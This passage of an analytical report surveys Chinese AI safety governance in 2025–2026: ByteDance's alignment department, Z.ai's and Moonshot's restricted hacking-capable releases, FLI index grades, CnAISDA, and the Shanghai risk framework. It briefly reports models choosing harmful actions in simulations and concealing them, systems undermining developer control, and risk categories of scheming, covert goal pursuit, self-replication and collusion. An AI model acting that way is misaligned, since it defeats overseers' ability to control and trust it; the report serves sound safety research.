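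ByteDance made the largest organisational change. In October 2026, its AI research unit, Seed, announced a new department called "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness" in an internal email, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*). The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. It takes over the existing Responsible AI team and some staff from the chatbot team. Its job is to write rules for model behaviour, build evaluations, train models to follow the rules, set up safeguards and monitor risks. Its remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which are not covered in the pledge signed by ByteDance's cloud business.

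The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* adds that Seed was recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promised the team computing power comparable to what the groups building its frontier models have. Seed also said it would seek independent validation from universities and other institutions. Direct access to the head of research and a share of the computing budget would partly solve the problem CAICT described, that a small safety team cannot influence a large company.

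Chinese press reports called Seed the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a separate department of this kind, and said that others had mostly treated safety as part of corporate compliance. Alibaba has a model-level safety team, so the claim is probably right only about the separate department. Lianhe Zaobao also reports that the team at Seed sees safety as a core capability that determines whether a model can be used at scale. This commercial argument is fairly reassuring, because it gives a company that accepts it a reason to keep paying for safety work when foreign interest fades. But in October 2026 the department had only been announced and had no test results to show.

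### Two releases that companies limited

The strongest evidence that a Chinese developer will give something up for safety comes from two releases in the second half of 2026, both related to hacking.

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu, which now operates internationally as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted time to test it and strengthen its controls. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted security partners and published its scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking ability. The weights have since appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

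GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from a stage of development in which Z.ai was deliberately improving the model's cybersecurity skills. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, and Z.ai attributed its gains to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes the release as an update focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity.

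Two weeks is long enough to find some of the ways a model can be misused and to train it to refuse more requests. The delay may also give security firms a head start in repairing flaws that the model can find. It cannot make an open-weight model permanently safe, because users can still remove the refusals. The newsletter article contrasts Z.ai's restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Unlike Z.ai's restriction, which expired, registration lasts as long as the company wants it to.

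Still, the delay gave Z.ai's rivals time to catch up while customers waited. The safeguards also seem to have affected users. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, a complaint on the model's Hugging Face page, GrizzlyBear5678 wrote of sometimes being unable to get anything done. One complaint is weak evidence, but safeguards added only for show would be unlikely to annoy anyone. But saying that a model is almost too good at hacking to release is also excellent advertising. Z.ai may have been motivated by both safety and publicity, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

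GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, is a less flattering case. Before its official release, it appeared as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, and became popular there before Z.ai confirmed that it was the developer. Companies often release models anonymously to get unbiased feedback. But Z.ai had signed a pledge to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and users who didn't know who had developed the model could not look up the company's disclosures.

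Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and planned to release as open weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data while keeping general coding skills. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found such material and vulnerability-research tasks in the text used midway through training and in the environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company removed them from both.

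Moonshot then measured the effect of the restrictions with an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions. The failure rate doubled, but the restricted model still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

Removing knowledge during training has an advantage over teaching refusals, because an attacker who wants to restore a missing ability in an open model has to find suitable data and pay for more training, rather than just strip out the refusals that block an existing one. The protection depends on how cheaply an attacker could restore the ability, which a comparison of two versions made by Moonshot does not measure.

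Moonshot also told the public, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express, that it aims not to publish the weights of a model that would push hacking ability beyond what any existing model can do. Moonshot was not among the seventeen original signatories of the December 2024 Commitments, but its rule is closer to a threshold than anything in them. However, the rule compares a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed level of harm, so if the best closed models become better at hacking, Moonshot can release more dangerous open ones. Under a Seoul-style threshold, a model could be too dangerous to release even if a more dangerous one already existed.

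Moonshot's announcement also came a week after the Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, so the company may have been thinking about compliance. Hacking is an easier risk to act on than biological weapons or loss of control, because the damage is familiar, Chinese companies are among the potential victims, and developers already have benchmarks for it. Restraint over hacking does not show that the same companies would hold back a model over a biological risk, for which none of them has published comparable results.

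### How the AI Safety Index scores Chinese firms

FLI's index is the most detailed attempt to grade Chinese and Western developers on one scale. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies, three of them Chinese: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It does not cover Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax.

FLI collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from companies' survey answers and from public material such as model documentation, research papers and benchmark results. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company from A to F in each area, using absolute standards and their own weights. FLI converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. It keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

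| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Best grade of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

Anthropic has the best overall grade. DeepSeek fails, as do xAI (0.65) and the French company Mistral (0.33). FLI concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem.

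The Chinese companies do best on current harms, a category that covers public safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarking and incident handling. Z.ai and Alibaba are one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this category, and well ahead of Meta. Chinese regulators require the companies' models to answer thousands of test questions before launch, so this is roughly what one would expect. The companies do worst on tests for dangerous capabilities and plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, where they have no such obligation.

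FLI gave a similar explanation. It noted that none of the three companies had a published safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and wrote that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. It described their strategy for highly advanced AI, which is to rely on government guidance, as "complete passivity." It credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers, building safety research into its products, and having some procedures for responding to incidents and reducing the risks of internal model use. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered the survey.

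In October 2025, scientists launched a public statement on the dangers of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed it. None of the leaders of the seven other companies that FLI examined had signed, although some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had. Zhang had also signed the Beijing red-lines statement in 2024. Z.ai still received an F for existential safety.

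The main reason to be careful with these grades is that reviewers can grade only what they can see. If DeepSeek did run frontier-risk evaluations in 2025, as the South China Morning Post's source said, it received the same F as a company that ran none. A low grade is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of carelessness. The grades still seem to me a fair measure of accountability, because the public can't rely on secret tests, and Alibaba and DeepSeek could have answered the survey.

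 Nor does answering the survey guarantee a better mark: Z.ai did so and still failed on risk assessment.

The choice of indicators also favours companies in Western institutions. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern participation in particular schemes: reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul Commitments, FLI's own survey and the superintelligence statement. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. No indicator covers the December 2024 Commitments or CAICT's disclosure website, so a Chinese company that reported there in full would get no specific credit for it. An extra indicator might not have changed the scores much, though, because the disclosures seem to contain little.

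A deeper disagreement is about who should be responsible for safety. FLI grades companies on their own initiative, while the Chinese system gives the state the leading role and expects companies to follow. A Chinese executive could reasonably ask why obeying a regulator counts for less than writing a voluntary policy, especially when FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This argument is strong for content and data, which Chinese rules cover in detail. It fails for biological weapons and loss of control because the binding rules had set no tests for those risks, so deferring to the regulator left nobody responsible for them.

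The panel is mostly Western, but one of its seven reviewers is Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. AI Frontiers also lists him among CnAISDA's leaders. The individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether he judged the Chinese companies differently from the other reviewers.

Small differences in score and changes over time deserve little weight. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful. Z.ai has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F since the previous edition, in winter 2025, but FLI also added indicators for safety incidents and military use. Military use is particularly hard to judge for Chinese firms because US officials allege military ties that Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

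FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, Moonshot restricted Kimi K3.1 Pro and ByteDance created its safety department. Of the three, only Z.ai is in the index. The delay might raise Z.ai's grade for risk assessment next time, but it lasted two weeks and followed no published rule, so it would do little to raise the company's grade for safety frameworks.

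## The China AI Safety and Development Association

If a Chinese developer does not test its models for catastrophic risks, or does not share the results, someone outside the company has to do the testing. In Britain and the United States, AI safety institutes do this. CnAISDA, which describes itself as their Chinese equivalent, is a network of eight existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Several members test models, but the network has no research team of its own, and so far it has mainly represented China in talks with foreign institutes.

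### Early warnings

Concern about catastrophic AI risk had circulated among Chinese technical experts since the late 2010s, according to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about CnAISDA's origins. Some of the people who later built the network spoke about the subject early on. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now heads a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, led the drafting of a set of AI principles in 2019, including that AI should be safe and controllable. That year, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, asked her for the Chinese view of AI safety. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) recalls telling him that if the two countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

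Xue Lan is a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021, a science ministry committee he chaired published ethical norms for AI. They included a norm that AI must always remain under human control, but none of them had legal force.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed it, including Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That October, Chinese and Western scientists met in Oxford and warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". The meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that Andrew Yao helps to convene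 and that produced the Beijing red-lines statement in March 2024. Yao and Xue also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI.

Yao has been just as blunt in China, which suggests he did not sign such statements only to please foreign colleagues. At WAIC in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao and the others signed as individuals, so the statements did not commit any Chinese institution to act.

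Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit in November 2023 despite fierce opposition, and a vice-minister of science and technology came with a delegation of academics, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). The delegates saw Britain and the United States announce their AI safety institutes, which showed that governments were prepared to test frontier models themselves and gave China a model to copy. Zeng later joined the advisory panel of the international scientific report that Bengio led, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the report.

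### The rival candidates of 2024

The idea of a Chinese institute first received public support in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, raised it in a panel discussion, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July, the Communist Party called for an AI safety supervision system in a major decision, which some observers took as a sign that an institute would follow.

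Several groups then appeared to be competing for the role:

- Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June.
- A body with a name similar to that of a safety institute opened in Shanghai in July.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, launched in September and works roughly as a safety institute for the city.
- By September there was also a website for a "China AI Development and Safety Network", which named no people or organisations.

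That September, Zeng told a UN audience about another body, a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he described as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. This is a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, which the anonymous website also used. Either someone had already chosen the name five months before the launch, or the founders later adopted one that was in circulation.

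In early November, experts in Beijing were still remarking that China had not announced an official body. This delay may be why China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco later that month, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings.

DigiChina collected three speculative explanations for China's absence: the bureaucracy may have moved slowly, the organisers may have preferred like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several side events in Paris, reported that the Chinese delegation saw the network as an attempt to set Western rules for testing AI without China. The founders of CnAISDA therefore had a practical reason to create it, since China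 needed a body that foreign institutes would recognise as a counterpart.

Singer and colleagues argue that building a network of existing institutions spared the government from choosing a winner. Neither of the new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai became a member, but Zeng's home institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences joined, and CnAISDA's website lists him among its leading experts.

### The launch in Paris

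CnAISDA came to public attention just before the Paris AI Action Summit, when the official list of side events described it as the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute. Its website was only in English and had many broken links. The site listed ten experts without their roles, and CnAISDA had not announced a director.

The launch took place on 11 February 2025. The organisers' account, *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the institute's head, Xue, chaired the meeting and said that CnAISDA would represent China in dealings with other countries' safety institutes. More than 150 people registered on site, and the organisers claimed an online audience of over 140,000.

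The organisers gave the theme as progress in AI technology and its application, aimed at narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI. Catastrophic risk was not the main subject. According to the organisers' summary, the Chinese speakers covered DeepSeek's low-cost models, draft legislation, industrial standards, and uses of AI in farming and healthcare. Yao spoke of "many risks and challenges" without naming any. The two speakers who talked directly about humans losing control of AI were foreign guests: Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Yao's remark at WAIC seven months earlier was much stronger, so his mild tone in Paris probably reflects the occasion more than his views.

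### Members and leading figures

CnAISDA's founding members include two universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks under the industry ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

| Member | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The network's address and phone number, and most of its prominent people |
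| Peking University | Academic expertise, including participants at the launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng's work on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Model evaluations and an annual conference that brings Chinese and foreign researchers together |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Experience of training large models, a widely used evaluation platform, and research on frontier risks |
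| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Technical research under Yao, and organisation of the Paris launch |
| CAICT | Commercial and safety testing, standards, and the companies' voluntary commitments |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Services to industry bodies and advice to government |

Some research by members deals with catastrophic risk. Xu Wei of Tsinghua, with co-authors from institutions including Shanghai Qi Zhi, ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 language models acting as agents in high-stakes situations such as wars. Many of the models chose harmful actions without a malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning were often riskier.

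CCID is the surprising member because it has little connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does some work for the defence industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may be there to represent the interests of industrial development and balance the safety researchers.

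The list does not include any AI companies, the cyberspace regulator or TC260. The network therefore includes the people who know how to test for biological or loss-of-control risks, but not the regulator that could require a company to submit to tests.

Yao gives the network scientific standing. He is China's only Turing Award winner, Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter, and his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua has produced founders and researchers for many of the country's AI start-ups. He also leads Shanghai Qi Zhi, so he has senior roles at two of the eight members. Xue connects the network to policy. He led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country but that no country can secure alone.

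Fu does not appear on CnAISDA's website, but she has been its most prominent spokesperson. She knows how to deal with foreign governments, and her centre at Tsinghua has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Zeng has the closest ties to the United Nations, where he sat on the secretary-general's AI advisory body and briefed the Security Council on extinction risk. In China, he belongs to a national committee on AI governance, and his Beijing institute tests Chinese models independently of CnAISDA.

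### The six-point initiative

At the launch, CnAISDA presented an initiative on international cooperation, in English and Chinese. It has six proposals:

1. Build a global governance framework with the United Nations as the central forum and a role for safety institutes in discussing common risks. Countries should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.
2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
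3. Agree on risks and red lines, give early warning of AI systems that could cause catastrophe, and invest more in safety research.
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research among governments, companies and scientists.
5. Cooperate on technical safeguards, through research networks and an international group of experts to identify and assess risks.
6. Help countries with less AI capacity through infrastructure, training and shared platforms for safety testing.

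The third proposal is closest in subject to the Seoul Commitments. In the English version, scientists and governments would set "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause catastrophe or threaten human existence. In the Chinese version, they would only give early warning (预警) of such systems. Without a threshold, a warning depends on someone's judgement at the time, so a government or company can dispute it more easily.

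However, both versions mention catastrophic and existential risk. If the concern were only for show, CnAISDA might have reserved that language for foreign readers.

Other differences show no clear pattern. The English introduction refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while the Chinese refers to AI *development* and safety governance. The English condemns manipulating public opinion as well as disinformation, while the Chinese mentions only making and spreading false information. The expert group would test and evaluate in the Chinese version, but only "assess" in the English. These differences look more like loose translation than a consistent plan to tell foreign and Chinese readers different things.

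The network's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be meant to stress safety abroad and development at home. This is plausible, but the English name was unsettled. The organisers' headline after the launch put development first, Fu called the body a "Network" instead of an "Association", and CGTN's *Live* (2025), the state broadcaster's notice for a forum that CnAISDA hosted that July, gave the theme as "AI Development and Security". The English-only website is stronger evidence of the audience the founders had in mind.

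The proposals also conflict with how Chinese companies work. The first is for a means to stop dangerous models from spreading, but a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall them. In the article she wrote after the summit, Fu accepted that open release carries risks but argued that it lets people find and fix safety flaws sooner. She said the secrecy of some large companies' models worried her more. She was answering Bengio, who had told her on a panel that bad actors could misuse open models. By her account, he agreed that openness makes problems easier to identify. Her argument is reasonable for flaws that a later version can correct, but not for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because people who misuse it can keep the old version.

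None of the six proposals obliges CnAISDA or its members to do anything. They contain no promise to test Chinese models, publish results or let foreign institutes examine a model.

### Compared with the British institute

CnAISDA's initiative describes the work of safety institutes in terms similar to the British institute's founding functions, but the two bodies have very different means of doing that work.

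| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Staff | More than 100 full-time | No dedicated staff as of October 2025 |
| Budget | £50 million a year | No budget of its own as of October 2025 |
| Testing | Its own staff test models for dangerous abilities, for example in biology and hacking | None of its own, though several members test models |
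| Access before release | Tests leading models before the public can use them | No sign of any right to it |
| Research | In-house, including work on how developers can show that a model is safe | Done by members under their own names |
| International work | One function among several | The main function |

The British figures come from Singer and colleagues, and the October 2025 findings on CnAISDA come from an AI Frontiers article by the same three people, so most of this comparison effectively comes from one source. Geopolitechs separately reached a similar view, calling CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

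Suppose a Chinese company is about to release an open-weight model that gives real help with biological weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the skill to find the problem, but it could test the model before release only if the company chose to share it. Otherwise, the laboratory could test it only after release, when anyone could have a copy. If the company were British and had given Britain's AI Security Institute access, government scientists might find the problem before release and warn the company and ministers, but they couldn't forbid the release.

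Canada, France and India also assigned AI safety work to groups of existing institutions, so CnAISDA's network form is not in itself a sign of bad faith. CnAISDA's initiative covers existential risk, whereas France and India did not mention the danger of losing control of AI when they announced their groups.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, an American organisation, thinks foreign observers were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the technical tools for testing, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to fit the results into national and international rules. He considers Shanghai AI Laboratory central because it trains large models itself, and so understands things that outsiders may miss when they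 can only send questions to a finished model. Its OpenCompass platform lets researchers compare models on hundreds of tests.

Triolo also sees a weakness in this arrangement, because the laboratory develops models, receives government support and has commercial operations, and could end up judging its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically influence whether regulators approve a model. China has more testing expertise than CnAISDA's lack of staff suggests, but that expertise gives the network no authority over developers.

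### Government backing

CnAISDA's founders said from the start that it had the Chinese government's support. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and the launch organisers used similar words. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris for the summit as Xi's special representative, but Concordia AI noted in its newsletter covering those months that no government representative had publicly endorsed the new body. Singer and colleagues thought the planning commission might be the department behind it.

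The commission's support became public at WAIC in July 2025. Huo Fupeng, director of its Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI described this as the first public confirmation of this support by an official.

The wording is so close to Fu's that it may be an agreed phrase, and it does not make clear whether support means money, a formal mandate or just permission. AI Frontiers still described the relationship as ambiguous three months after Huo spoke. Huo's presence still matters because the planning commission's support could help CnAISDA be heard within China. It also makes CnAISDA less likely to police AI companies strictly, since that could slow the industry the commission wants to expand.

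### Activity since the launch

In March 2025, a month after the launch, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers by organisations under American jurisdiction. Such listings usually follow alleged ties to a foreign military. The restrictions don't cover ordinary conversation, but AI Frontiers expected them to discourage contact because their limits are unclear for technical work. An American evaluator could probably discuss risks with the academy at a conference, but a joint test might require exchanging software, model weights or detailed methods, and the American side would have to ask its lawyers whether this counted as a technology transfer.

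The listing affects one of CnAISDA's more internationally active members. The academy has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations in the past, so there were relationships to build on. Because CnAISDA is a network, foreign institutes can still deal with Tsinghua or CAICT, which limits the damage. But Chinese resentment of the US lists remained strong. At WAIC 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin, also of the Asia Society, found that attendees' most frequent request of Washington was to remove Chinese firms from the lists.

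CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was the three-hour session at WAIC in July 2025 where CAICT released the 2025 Commitments Framework. Concordia AI counted it as the first of the conference's main forums to focus explicitly on AI safety. An executive vice-mayor of Shanghai opened it, and Yao and Xue took part. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which the Framework names. CnAISDA also held panels on risks from AI agents and on technical verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement.

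Days earlier, Yao, Xue and Fu had signed the Shanghai Consensus at the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety. Earlier statements in the series had mostly described the danger as a future one, but this one said that some existing systems could already undermine their developers' attempts to control them and tended to do so. CnAISDA did not issue the statement, and its leaders seem to speak most plainly when they sign as individuals.

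A year later, their language at CnAISDA's own events had become more specific. On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, the network held a closed evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, which it described in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Yao listed three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's thinking. By then Xi had also spoken of loss of control over AI in his speech at the same conference, according to DigiChina's *Forum*.

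Yao also presented the Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei spoke about safety tests, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced a "maturity model", a scale for rating an organisation's ability to manage AI safety. More than 70 people took part, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Foreign interest had therefore continued despite the US listing and the Trump administration's doubts about international safety work, although the organisers did not say which participants came from safety institutes.

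The organisers reported no joint test or agreement with a foreign institute, and no new staff or funding. They still described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and named the same eight founding institutions. They said it would continue research on evaluating frontier models and promote safety standards. The topics for open discussion that evening included what role AI safety research institutions should play.

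## Frontier-risk frameworks and how their thresholds work

The December 2024 Commitments set no limits on dangerous capabilities. At WAIC in July 2025, two research organisations, Shanghai AI Laboratory (a CnAISDA member) and Concordia AI, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Shanghai framework), which proposed such limits. Concordia AI called it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, and presented it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models.

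The idea of two warning lines is a year older. At WAIC 2024, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which the safety of AI systems should improve in proportion to their capabilities. That December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) described the yellow line as a threshold that shows when a system's capabilities "approach a dangerous level". Models need only basic testing until they cross it, after which they need stricter safety measures. The paper presents the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's, which tie a company's safeguards to how capable its models have become.

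### Lines and zones

A developer that follows the Shanghai framework works through six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied the first version to 18 models, covers seven risks:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
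- strategic deception and scheming, where a model hides its aims or abilities from its developers
- uncontrolled AI research, where a model secretly pursues a different goal while developing AI
- self-replication, where a model copies itself onto other machines without supervision
- collusion, where several AI agents work together, for example to commit fraud

The list has little in common with the 31 content risks in the national standard.

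For each risk, the developer considers together the deployment environment (the setting in which people use the model), the threat source (whoever or whatever could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen). For example, a model that can write attack code is less dangerous in a service that checks its customers than in one open to everybody.

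The red line is an "intolerable threshold", which the laboratory also describes as an unacceptable outcome. Yellow lines are "early warning indicators", or concrete scenarios that could lead to that outcome. Together they sort models into three zones:

- Green: the risk is manageable. The developer may deploy the model routinely and keeps monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. In the framework's second version, this means checking customers' identities, restricting what goes into and comes out of the model, and overseeing where and how people use it.
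- Red: the developer suspends "development and/or deployment" until it has adequately reduced the risk.

Under the "and/or" wording, a company could stop a release while continuing to train the model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the consequence even more weakly, saying that crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions.

The developer makes these decisions. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the Shanghai framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai for models with public weights, the governance part of the second version concentrates on risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability inside the company. The Seoul Commitments have the same weakness, because under them the company also judges its own model.

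### Numbers and judgements

Cyber offence has the clearest numerical thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory recommended two yellow lines, both safety scores, so a lower score means a more dangerous model. The first is 0.6 on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises used to judge how much a model could help a human attacker. The second is 0.5 on PACEbench, which tests whether a model can carry out attacks by itself. A model that scores below either line may be in the yellow zone, and its developer should add safeguards before release.

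The laboratory chose these thresholds in light of its own results, and every model it tested passed. It is therefore unclear whether the thresholds mark the onset of danger or are just below the scores of mid-2025 models. The laboratory did call them a preliminary reference. Although all the models had passed, it would not rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow lines, and it recommended stronger safeguards for models that came close.

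A model crosses the cyber red line when it becomes able to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks, and deciding whether it has done so is a matter of judgement. The laboratory considered existing benchmarks too limited and unrealistic to detect this ability. It wanted models tested in detailed simulations of critical infrastructure, with cybersecurity professionals helping to make the final decision. This approach seems right, since an invented numerical threshold would look rigorous without being so. The drawback is that a company with a very valuable model can dispute a judgement for longer than it can dispute a score.

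xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets a limit for biological and chemical risks that requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, according to the Future of Life Institute's indicator on risk analysis (2025). This limit measures whether the model refuses, whereas the Shanghai cyber scores measure what a model can do. A refusal rate is close to useless as a limit for open-weight models.

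### A biological example

A good test is the pathogen case that the December 2024 Commitments handled badly, in which a model guides someone with basic laboratory training through a step that normally requires an expert.

The developer first asks who might use the model and for what. The laboratory's report distinguishes four kinds of actor, from novices with equipment at home to groups of hundreds of researchers. It also distinguishes three threats: making known agents easier to obtain, making existing agents more harmful, and developing new ones. This case involves the first threat and an actor near the low end of that range.

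The emergency-preparedness paper quotes one of the framework's biological red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". This wording doesn't specify how much the barriers must be lowered. A good textbook lowers them slightly, so somebody has to decide how much is intolerable.

The developer then tests the relevant capability, solving problems in laboratory work. One test, BioLP-Bench, has 800 cases built from biological protocols with planted errors. The model has to find the error that would make the experiment fail and ignore the harmless ones, and a second model marks its answers. The published yardstick is the human expert score of 38.4 percent, which compares the model with people and is not a limit derived from the harm it could cause.

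A model that scores 50 percent would beat the experts, but that would not necessarily put it in the red zone. Several models had already beaten the experts by July 2025, and the laboratory put none of them there. For biological and chemical risk, it concluded that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. The model might also do worse than experts on a second test, a set of multiple-choice questions about protocols. Experts score 79.0 percent on it, and the best model in the study scored slightly lower. The framework leaves the developer to weigh such results against each other.

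Both tests measure the risk only indirectly. The laboratory acknowledged that the most direct method is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. It used automated benchmarks to set a preliminary risk level and to show where deeper assessment is needed. A careful developer would therefore treat the model as yellow, commission the deeper assessment and, in the meantime, offer the model only to vetted customers, with filters on biological questions. It would then test the model again with those safeguards in place.

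If the safeguards hold, the company's own committee may approve a controlled release. If the model still gives intolerable help, it is in the red zone and the company must suspend it. The December 2024 Commitments did not specify this last step. But a company that has not adopted the framework can ignore the result, and so far developers have only been invited to use it.

### Compared with OpenAI

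OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* starts from the size of the harm, while the Shanghai framework starts from its type.

| | Shanghai framework | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven named risks in the 2025 report, including persuasion and collusion | Risks of severe harm from its most advanced models, with cyber offence among the listed categories |
| Threshold of harm | Unacceptable outcomes, described in words for each risk | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
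| How the developer decides | Benchmark scores for some yellow lines, expert judgement for red lines | A "holistic risk assessment" |
| Halting | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced | Under its separate Preparedness Framework of 2025, it may release more dangerous models if safeguards are strong enough |
| Outside checks | Experts help to judge the cyber red line | Feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments |
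| Whose models | Any developer that chooses to adopt it | OpenAI's own |

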